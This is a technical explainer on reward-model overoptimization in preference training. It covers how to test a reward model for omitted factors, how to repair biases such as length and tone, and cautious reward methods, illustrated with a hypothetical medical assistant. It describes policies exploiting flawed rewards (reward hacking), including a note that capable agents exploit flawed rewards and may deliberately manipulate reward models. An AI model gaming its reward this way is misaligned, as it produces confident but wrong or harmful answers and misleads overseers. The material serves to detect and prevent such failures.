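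If a proxy were the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, the true reward would rise by a constant share of every gain in the proxy and would never fall. Noise alone may therefore explain a true reward that rises more slowly than the proxy, but a fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to failures outside the training data, including proxies that don't depend on relevant features. A fall may therefore mean that the reward model omits a factor or relies on a stand-in feature, though it doesn't identify which.

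Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have the same problem, even though they do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for them. Smaller models relied more heavily on length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline.

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward can't exceed

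σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the share of known responses that could serve as answers to a new prompt. More optimisation stops helping once K passes the logarithm. If the health company has 100,000 comparisons from general chat, and only one response in 10,000 could answer a given medical question, the logarithm is about 3.0. Best-of-n reaches that at an n of about 56.

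That number is only an illustration, because the model treats the rewards of different responses as independent. The general pattern has better support. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log M, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The labels came from the gold model, so they reflected everything it rewarded, whereas ordinary preference data may not reflect everything the labelers value.

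### Do benchmark scores predict the result?

Optimisation tests take a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues ran their benchmark on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model in about 8 minutes, while each of their training runs took two days on 16 GPUs. If benchmark accuracy predicted the outcome of training, the company could skip the training run.

| Study | Reward models compared | Use of the reward model | Correlation between accuracy and result |
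|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 14 | Reinforcement learning | About −0.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | Reinforcement learning | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimisation | 0.77 |

The negative figure comes from results that Malik and colleagues published, excluding three reward models they deliberately trained badly. It is negative because they also chose to include mismatched pairs of policy and reward model. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Nine reward models from the same lineage as the policy, trained on similar prompts, all raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores, from 69.4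 to 72.9, but raised the policy only to between 54.5 and 56.4. These three also had the best best-of-16 results in the experiment. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark and in selection, yet improve a policy of a different lineage only slightly. This can happen even when the mismatch is small, since the policy and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training.

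Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn played the true reward for the other nine. They measured the outcome as a share of the possible improvement:

(true reward after training on the proxy − starting value) / (true reward after training on the true reward − starting value)

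Accuracy predicted this share moderately well on average, but models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. Rewording the test prompts weakened the prediction for reinforcement learning, and comparing five responses per prompt instead of two improved it slightly. Taking the test responses from the policy before training did not consistently help, but those responses would not have included whatever the policy learned to write later. An omitted factor also produces systematic errors, unlike the random errors of reversed labels, so accuracy may be a worse guide to omissions than these correlations suggest.

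*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of the three studies to judge trained policies by human votes. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes from members of the public. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, within the margin of error. The reward models' accuracy on human preference data was the best predictor of the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes among these leading reward models.

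With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the measure that produced it was the best of many the study tried. The most useful finding for an audit is that a reward model's scores on its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The study suggests that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak, so the health company should give more attention to the worst group of questions than to the overall score. Benchmarks can eliminate poor reward models with little compute, but this evidence doesn't justify skipping the optimisation test.

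### Running the test

Best-of-n selection comes first because it needs no training and is easy to interpret. The company could take 200 medical questions, half with strong evidence behind the answer and half with weak evidence, and have the assistant write 256 answers to each. For each question, the company saves the first answer, the answer the reward model scores highest among the first 16, and the one it scores highest among all 256. Clinicians then compare the top-scoring answer of 16 with the first answer, and the top-scoring answer of 256 with that of 16, without seeing the scores or knowing which answer is which. The 400 comparisons would take about 13 hours at two minutes each.

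The two groups of questions need separate curves because an average can hide a decline in one group. In the earlier two-feature example, best-of-16 selection raised the true reward by 4.6 when tone and evidence went together and lowered it by 1.1 when they conflicted. If each case covers half the questions, the average still rises by about 1.8, so the test appears to pass. With 100 questions in a group, a win rate below about 40 per cent for the more strongly selected answer is a clear sign of decline.

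The next step is a short training run, because best-of-n can only pick from what the reference policy already writes. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also show that success in selection doesn't guarantee success in training. Several choices affect what the run can reveal.

The test should optimise harder than the company plans to in real training, because a peak can be recognised only after the score starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training details, but if it holds for the company, one run with little or no penalty and regular checkpoints covers many possible settings. KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the run with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it for the same improvement. The increase in the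 reward model's score is a better one.

The company should start the test from the version of the assistant it will train, and repeat the test if it later switches to a different model, even a closely related one. The evidence on model size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, whereas Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues also caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. If a weak policy passes the test, that is therefore poor evidence that a much stronger one would.

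**Which independent measure.** No single measure is both cheap and trustworthy.

| Measure | What it adds | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who don't see the scores | Medical knowledge that the crowd workers lacked | Claims they have no time to check |
| An AI judge with access to trial reports and a drug-interaction database | Enough judgements to grade every checkpoint | Considerations to which language models give little weight |
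| A second reward model trained on other people's labels | A very cheap check on every answer | Anything absent from both datasets |
| Later outcomes for volunteers in a supervised trial | Evidence that doesn't depend on how an answer reads | Rare harms, and harms that appear slowly |

The company could have the AI judge score every checkpoint and clinicians score three or four, including the last. If their scores diverge as training continues, the AI judge's curve is no longer reliable. This check is needed because in the Rubric Dropout experiments, a weaker judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's had peaked.

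The company should write down a stopping rule before the test starts. For example, it could stop when clinicians clearly prefer an earlier checkpoint in either group of questions, or when the score has risen by twice the planned amount. In real training, it should stop before the earliest peak in any group that matters. The best of ten checkpoints may have scored well partly by chance, so clinicians should grade the chosen checkpoint again on new questions.

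Casper and colleagues object that this kind of evaluation is noisy and depends on many arbitrary choices, such as the training algorithm and the amount of computing power. Repeating the run with two or three random seeds gives some idea of the noise, but the company would have to vary the other choices too to learn how much they affect the result.

Even a well-run test can miss an omitted factor that doesn't affect the overall curve. If drug warnings neither raise nor lower the score, and nothing competes with them for space, the assistant will go on giving them about as often as before while its other qualities improve. The clinicians' ratings will rise, and the reward model will pass the test. By counting the warnings at each checkpoint, the auditor can detect a specific loss, such as a drop from 30 to 10 per cent of relevant answers as the score rises, even when the overall rating improves.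 Counterfactual pairs can reveal the omission even when the frequency doesn't change.

### When the independent measure has the same gap

The main weakness of an optimisation test is that the independent measure may leave out the same factor as the reward model. Casper and colleagues note that people usually evaluate the trained policy by human approval, which is also what the reward model learned from, so failures in training and evaluation are correlated. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o had this problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a version of it in their own work. They use the gold model as the true reward, so their curves can't show where human labels differ from what people want.

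The company can partly test the measure by creating an omission on purpose. It trains a second reward model on data in which every preference for a drug warning has a random label, optimises against that model, and gives the answers to the same clinicians without telling them about the change. If they don't notice the missing warnings, their approval of the real assistant is weak evidence that it gives those warnings. This resembles the planted biases that Wang and colleagues used to check their search, but it works only for factors the company can name. If neither the crowd workers nor the clinicians consider whether a patient can afford the supplement, scores on both measures will rise even as the assistant learns to recommend expensive brands.

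## Repairing an omission and checking the repair

Suppose the health company's tests find that its reward model gives almost no weight to warnings about drug interactions and too much to a confident tone. These faults need different repairs, because reducing the weight on tone won't increase the weight on warnings.

| Repair | An ignored factor, such as a warning | A wrongly rewarded feature, such as tone | Main requirement |
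|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new preference pairs | Can supply it | Can reduce it | Labels from people who can judge the factor |
| Add a term or criterion to the reward | Can supply it | Can penalise it | A way to measure the factor in every response |
| Remove a direction from the model's internal representation | Cannot supply it | Can reduce it, if the model represents it simply | Examples with and without the feature |
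| Cancel the feature's influence at scoring time | Cannot supply it | Can reduce it | A list of the features to cancel |

New pairs cost the most because clinicians have to label them and the company has to retrain the model. An added term takes effect immediately, and anyone can read it. Edits and scoring-time corrections need little data and no retraining.

### Supplying a factor with new pairs or an added term

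The company can build new pairs the way it built its altered-prompt test, using the same two answers for a user who takes a blood thinner and for one who takes no medicines. Clinicians would presumably prefer the answer with the warning only for the first user, so neither length nor tone alone could predict the labels.

A few hundred pairs that differ only in the omitted feature may be enough to repair the omission. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred a response with a list to the same response without the list 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs that differed only in the list, and always labelled the response with the list as the preferred one. Adding pairs equal to 0.14 per cent of the dataset raised the figure to 71.5 per cent,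 and adding 0.7 per cent raised it to 77.5 per cent. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the filtering, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs.

The bias in that experiment was deliberate, and a list is much easier to recognise than an interaction between two drugs, so the company should treat 500 as a low estimate. Movva and colleagues corrected a reward model's bias against refusals by reversing 1,000 labels, which is closer to a real repair and needed a similar amount of data.

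Deleting pairs is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs with lists or bold text, which made up 57 per cent of the dataset. The model's preference for both formats almost disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent on difficult chat questions and from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent on safety questions. Deletion also can't add information about a factor missing from the remaining pairs.

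Retraining can disturb preferences that nobody meant to change. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, which other researchers had made by retraining the reward model FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases. The new data didn't deal with formatting, yet the preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent and the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent.

An added term avoids retraining. The company could use

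new score = r + b × m

where m is 1 if the answer contains a warning that this user needs and 0 otherwise. The clinicians' 92 per cent preference for the warning suggested a value of about 2.4 for b. The effect on a trained policy also depends on λ, the weight of the KL penalty, because the best policy multiplies the odds of a warning by e^(b/λ) if nothing else in the score depends on it. If 10 per cent of the relevant answers contained a warning before, 55 per cent would contain one after training with λ = 1, and 93 per cent with λ = 0.5.

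The policy will optimise m as well. If m only checks for keywords, a stock sentence about interactions will earn the 2.4 points on every relevant answer, whether or not it names the right drug. A language model with access to an interaction database would be harder to exploit. Adding a criterion to a rubric has the same effect as adding a term, but the judge may be too lenient, as in the Rubric Dropout experiments. The added term is probably the better choice for a rule that a database can check, but the company needs new pairs for the fit between confidence and evidence, because no simple check can measure it.

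### Removing a direction

Many reward models compute the score from a weighted sum, w·h, where h is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in h that corresponds to a bias. For hedging, they take answers that begin with "I'm not entirely sure" and the same answers without those words. They average h over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. With this direction called p, the edit replaces h with

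h − α × (p·h) × p

At α = 1, the edit removes the entire component of h along p. Suppose that w·p is −0.3 and that hedging raises p·h by 4. The original model then lowers a hedged answer's score by 1.2 points, and the edit removes this penalty.

The same formula shows why this edit can't repair an omission. If the score doesn't depend on a feature that has its own direction p, then w·p is zero and removing p leaves every score unchanged. A developer could instead increase the weight along p, but only if h represents the feature, and they would need labels to decide by how much.

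Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent. On school mathematics problems, the older model preferred long answers, while several newer ones sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Developers had selected the newer models' training data to discourage verbosity and had apparently overcorrected. The edit reduced both the bias toward long answers and the bias toward short ones.

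The results for hedging are more relevant to the health assistant. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer was hedged. After the edit, every model scored direct answers higher on questions it had got right and hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. The models evidently had some information about how much confidence was justified, but a general bias against hedging had masked it. Removing a bias can therefore uncover a factor the model already represents. These questions had fixed answers, however, so the experiment doesn't show that the models can judge the strength of medical evidence.

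How much of the confidence directions to remove differs between models. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's preference for a high-confidence label and whether it answered the question correctly. Removing the directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where removing half left it unchanged.

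Editing did not reduce sycophancy without other losses. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each model could answer when the user made no suggestion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favoured agreeing with the user 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Edits that reduced this also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused some other loss. Agreement and correctness seem to share a direction in h, so removing one damages the other. The researchers also found that scores depended weakly on how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. They think this effect depends too much on context for a single direction to capture.

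Where the edits reduced a bias, they lowered accuracy only slightly. The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. But the paper's test for harm allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. Best-of-64 selection gives better evidence that the length edit works in use. The edit raised accuracy on mathematics questions from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, and on general requests it improved a length-adjusted win rate for four of the five models. For the general requests, the researchers had to find a new length direction from similar requests, because the best direction depends on the kind of question.

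### Choosing corrections automatically

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare edits for a list of attributes in advance and choose among them for each new dataset. They first train a sparse autoencoder in which certain entries stand for named attributes, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. They then find a direction for each attribute and reduce the reward model's final weights, w, along that direction. They choose the edit strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new unlabeled dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how closely the score follows them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits.

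Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene on a reward model's neurons without changing its weights. They find neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Whenever the model scores a response, they set those neurons to their median values, to estimate how two responses would compare if they were alike on these features. Fixing the neurons is a causal intervention, but they are selected by correlation, so a neuron that tracks length may also carry information about completeness, which the method would then erase.

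| | BIASREDUCER | Shinoda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The final weights | Up to 1.7% of neurons, at each scoring |
| Reward models tested | 5 | 2 |
| Change in accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs | +5 to +13 points | +1.9 and −0.8 points |
| Attributes | Fixed list, with a new selection for each dataset | Fixed list of five |

The hard pairs in RM-Bench, on which BIASREDUCER looks clearly better, are those in which the better response has the plainer style, so a correction that simply penalised a polished style would also do well on them. Shinoda and colleagues show this with an earlier length correction, which raised FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent but lowered it on easy pairs, where the better response is also the more polished, from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent.

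The training runs are better evidence for BIASREDUCER. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies against both the original reward model and the edited one, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers. One policy scored 4.53 out of 10 for quality with the edited model and 4.29 with the original, while the other scored almost the same with both (4.01 and 4.02). Both policies wrote shorter, less sycophantic answers with the edited model.

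Neither method would help with the missing drug warnings. An omitted feature has almost no correlation with the score, so BIASREDUCER would rank it near the bottom, and holding a feature constant can't make a model reward it.

Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies on preferences from the corrected reward models. With one reward model, two older length corrections shortened the policy's answers but increased the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66 with one and 0.62 with the other. Shinoda and colleagues' method left the average at 0.49. The effect is small and didn't appear with the other reward model, but it suggests that correcting one feature can push a policy towards another.

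### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this problem and studies it in detail. Reward bias substitution happens when a repair reduces a reward model's reliance on one feature and policy training then exploits another. It can happen because the features that reward models wrongly favour tend to correlate with each other and with real quality.

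Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model for 600 steps. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To discourage long answers, the researchers changed the reward to

score − c × (number of tokens) / 100

with c set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each setting. The table gives averages for the settings without a penalty and with the strongest one.

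| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

After the repair, the policy was more confident but got many more open questions wrong. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and declared the repair a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

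It is less certain how the penalty did this. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to optimisation shifting from length to confidence, since hedging takes words and reward models tend to give it lower scores. But shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy by itself. The penalty was also strong, since at c = 8 cutting 34 tokens raises the score by 2.7 points. A weaker penalty, or one that applied only above a certain length, might have done less damage.

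They also found evidence that a length penalty could favour sycophancy, although it did not do so in the training experiment. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and prompt.

### Classifying what a repair did

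Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing two policies trained from the same reference policy, one against the original reward model and the other against the repaired one. They check whether the true reward is higher or lower under the second policy, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

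| True reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | Silent non-op (no visible effect) | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell if TriviaQA accuracy stands for the true reward and stated confidence counts as spurious.

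Overcorrection may mean that the repair was too strong or that the feature carried real information about quality. Testing the repair at partial strength helps distinguish the two. If some weaker version raises the true reward, the original repair was too strong, but if every version lowers it, the feature was probably worth keeping.

Lamparth and colleagues add a label for repairs whose outcome depends on the data used to calculate them. For example, a correction estimated from crowd workers' comparisons might succeed, while the same method applied to an AI judge's comparisons overcorrects.

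### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

Their Theorem 3.9 states that a fixed test set can give identical results for successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds for every score a developer could calculate from the test set, including scores that use the true reward.

The proof needs only three features: length (x₁), another spurious feature (x₂) and real quality (x₃). The reward model's score is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the true reward is x₃, and the repair subtracts x₁. In the audit distribution, the features are independent and standard normal. Because these choices are fixed, the test results are also fixed.

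Only the reference policy varies. Its features are also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but x₁ may correlate with x₂ and x₃. Training with a KL penalty shifts each feature's average according to these correlations, so subtracting x₁ from the score changes the trained policy's average x₂ by −ρ₁₂/λ and its average true reward by −ρ₁₃/λ, where ρ₁₂ and ρ₁₃ are the correlations of x₁ with x₂ and x₃. The four cases below use λ = 1.

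| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in x₂ | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had improved quality by accident. The same repair helps in the first row because longer answers there tend to be worse.

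The third row counts as substitution even though the policy ends up with less of the other spurious feature, because the definition includes a change in either direction. This is an odd use of the word, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. If ρ₁₂ were −0.5, x₂ would rise by 0.5 and the rest of the argument would stay the same.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also requires the test responses to come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and the developer knows λ, the developer can estimate what a trained policy would do by weighting each response by e^(score/λ). Best-of-n selection from the reference policy uses the same kind of information. Both methods become unreliable if training leads to answers that the reference policy almost never produces.

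By contrast, Theorem 3.10 shows that if the developer also has the two trained policies' responses, the change in true reward and the changes in the other features correctly identify the outcome. This follows because the outcomes are defined by exactly those changes, which are averages over the two policies' responses.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Scores and features must be bounded over the responses that the reference policy can write. No feature may duplicate a combination of the others, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. This last condition can fail in practice, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. The developer must also know which features are spurious and be able to measure the true reward. The theorem is about the best possible policies for the two rewards, which real training only approximates.

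### What published repairs have shown

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish a successful mitigation by the review's definition. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of the two was Fein and colleagues' linear edit, developed by several of the review's researchers, which still raised the true reward with four of five reward models. Another 12 reported that a trained or selected policy had improved, but not what had happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure a change in the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which is what changed in the length-penalty experiment.

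Many of the repairs may still have worked, and the review's standard is stricter than the one their developers were trying to meet.

A re-test of a published length correction shows that a repair can pass one check and still go wrong. The correction, proposed by Huang and colleagues, estimates how the score varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four recent reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics questions, all five models ended up favouring longer answers. The correction lowered a length-adjusted win rate with two reward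 models and raised it with two others. With one model, it reduced mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one prompt asks for a definition and has answers of 50 and 100 words, both scoring 1. Another asks for an essay and has answers of 450 and 500 words, both scoring 5. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but across all four answers the correlation between score and length is 0.99, and a straight line fitted to them rises by about 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the scores brings the overall correlation to zero, but it also gives the shorter answer to each prompt an advantage of about half a point.

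The company can avoid this particular mistake by estimating any correction from differences between answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues' edit reduced the within-prompt correlation on the general requests from 0.10 to 0.04.

### A checklist for the health company

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on policies optimised against the repaired model, tracking other features, reporting the scale of the scores and using more than one reference policy. Their framework covers repairs that remove a bias, but the same measurements should work equally well for a repair that adds a missing factor, as long as the company also checks that the factor now affects the score.

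1. Before testing, write down which features to track, which direction of change would be harmful, and how large a change is acceptable.
2. Check that the repair worked at all. For drug warnings, use medicines and questions that the new pairs didn't include, with both users who need the warning and users who don't.
3. Run the same best-of-n selection or short training run against the original and the repaired reward model, starting from the same reference policy.
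4. Have clinicians compare the two sets of answers without knowing which is which.
5. Measure length, stated confidence and agreement with mistaken users in both sets, along with the company's own factors, such as advice to see a doctor.
6. Report results separately for questions with strong and weak evidence, and calculate correlations within prompts.
7. Compare the spread of scores before and after the repair. If it changed, rescale the repaired scores to the original spread and repeat the run.
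8. Repeat the comparison with a reference policy from a different model family.
9. If the company estimated the correction from data, estimate it again from a second dataset and see whether the outcome changes.

The spread of the scores matters because multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on training as dividing the KL penalty by that constant. In the three-feature example, subtracting x₁ reduces the standard deviation of the scores in the audit distribution from 1.73 to 1.41, which makes the KL penalty about 22 per cent stronger relative to the scores. The policy would then change less during training even if the repair had done nothing else, and a developer might mistake weaker optimisation for a better reward.

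Small samples can hide substitution. Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 among answers. With 200 answers from each policy, the standard error of the difference is 0.02, so a rise of 0.04, as in the length-penalty experiment, would barely be detectable. With 1,000 answers from each, the standard error falls to about 0.009. An AI grader can measure features like confidence and length on that many answers, so the clinicians can focus on comparing overall quality.

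The company can use a failed check to choose the next repair. Suppose the new pairs make warnings appear where users need them, but also make clear recommendations less common when the evidence is strong. To fix this, the company would need pairs in which both answers contain the warning and only the clarity of the recommendation differs, rather than more warning pairs.

### How far the guarantee goes

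Passing these checks rules out substitution only among the features that the company measured. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters most for omissions because a factor that nobody listed before the repair will probably still be missing from the list afterwards. Their comparison also uses averages, so a rise in stated confidence on questions with weak evidence and an equal fall on questions with strong evidence would cancel out.

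It can be hard to decide whether a feature counts as spurious. Length is partly informative, since a fuller answer is sometimes a better one. It may then count as relevant under the paper's definition, and a shift towards longer answers would not register as substitution. The company should therefore track any feature it worries about, whether or not it counts as spurious.

The guarantee also depends on a measure of the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues could use TriviaQA because its questions have known answers. The health company has only its clinicians' judgement. If they overlook a factor, a repair that makes that factor worse can still appear in the top row of the table.

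How often substitution happens in practice is unclear. The full training experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one kind of penalty. Of the two other features in its main results, confidence shifted and sycophancy did not. This evidence is enough to justify checking every repair, but it gives no reason to expect most repairs to fail.

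## Limiting harm from factors that remain unknown

After every test and repair, the health company's reward model may still leave out a factor that nobody has thought of. The company can still train cautiously where the preference data provide little evidence, and arrange the release so that harm shows up early and is easy to undo.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an early proposal of this kind, deals with rewards that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her reward covers the target, dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never considered and the reward doesn't penalise. If the shortest route crosses the lava, a robot that follows the reward as written will drive through it.

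Their alternative is to treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the setting she designed it for. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour there. Let w be one possible set of true weights on the terrain features. Let φ be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it optimises Alice's reward in the design setting. Then

P(w, given Alice's reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

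where P(w) is how plausible the weights were beforehand and β is how reliably Alice designs rewards. Z(w) adds up exp(β × w·φ′) over all the rewards she could have written, with φ′ the feature amounts each would have led to. Dividing by Z(w) removes the advantage of weights that make every possible behaviour look good, since those weights don't explain why she chose this reward.

The design setting has no lava, so the lava entry is zero in φ and in every φ′. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the formula, and the robot's estimate of that weight is the same as before Alice wrote anything. When two features always occur together in the design setting, only the sum of their weights affects the formula, as in preference training.

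This uncertainty affects the robot's behavior only if the robot plans with it. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1. The short route takes 8 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a detour takes 12. The robot considers three equally likely weights for a lava cell.

| Weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −28 | −12 |
| 0 | −8 | −12 |
| +10 | +12 | −12 |
| Average of the three | −8 | −12 |
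| Worst of the three | −28 | −12 |

A robot that plans for the average case takes the short route, as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot plan for the worst case, and it takes the detour.

They tested this on simulated grids. The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The cautious robot avoided lava that the literal robot drove into. In another test, two sensors had always agreed until the robot met lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, Alice had built no lava feature, so the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. Caution still worked when her reward was a weighted sum of those readings. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier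 that sorted cells into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A neural reward model is probably most like the classifier case.

One obstacle to using the method on a larger scale is that computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. For a language model, that would mean a training run for each reward. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the paper uses only weighted sums of features. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, along with the lava.

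Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for choosing those questions. In its example, Alice's program for buying flights picks the right flight in her test, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. The program offers her two deliberately incomplete rewards. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight, and her choice of the second reveals the missing penalty. Short questions also reduce the computation, because Z(w) then covers only the rewards on offer. With simulated answers, as few as five randomly chosen short questions gave better results in new settings than the original method.

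A related method, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has the designer write a separate reward for each setting and treats each one as evidence about the true reward. Both methods can recover a missing weight, but only for a feature the program can already use, as it could with the overnight flights. If nobody had recorded departure times, questions about weights would not have revealed the problem.

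### Turning disagreement into caution

For rewards learned from preference pairs, a developer can keep several candidates with less computation by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that all fit the same data. The developer then lowers the reward where the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores. The table applies these rules to two invented answers, each scored by five models.

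| Rule | Answer A: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Answer B: 4, 4, 3, 3, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | −0.1 |

The mean favours B although one model scores it very low, while the other rules favour A. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

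cautious reward = −τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ))

As τ becomes very large, the formula approaches the mean, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. At τ = 1, the full formula gives B a score of −0.4, so the variance approximation penalizes B slightly too little.

Taking the lowest score across reward models makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which preference training alone doesn't give them. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

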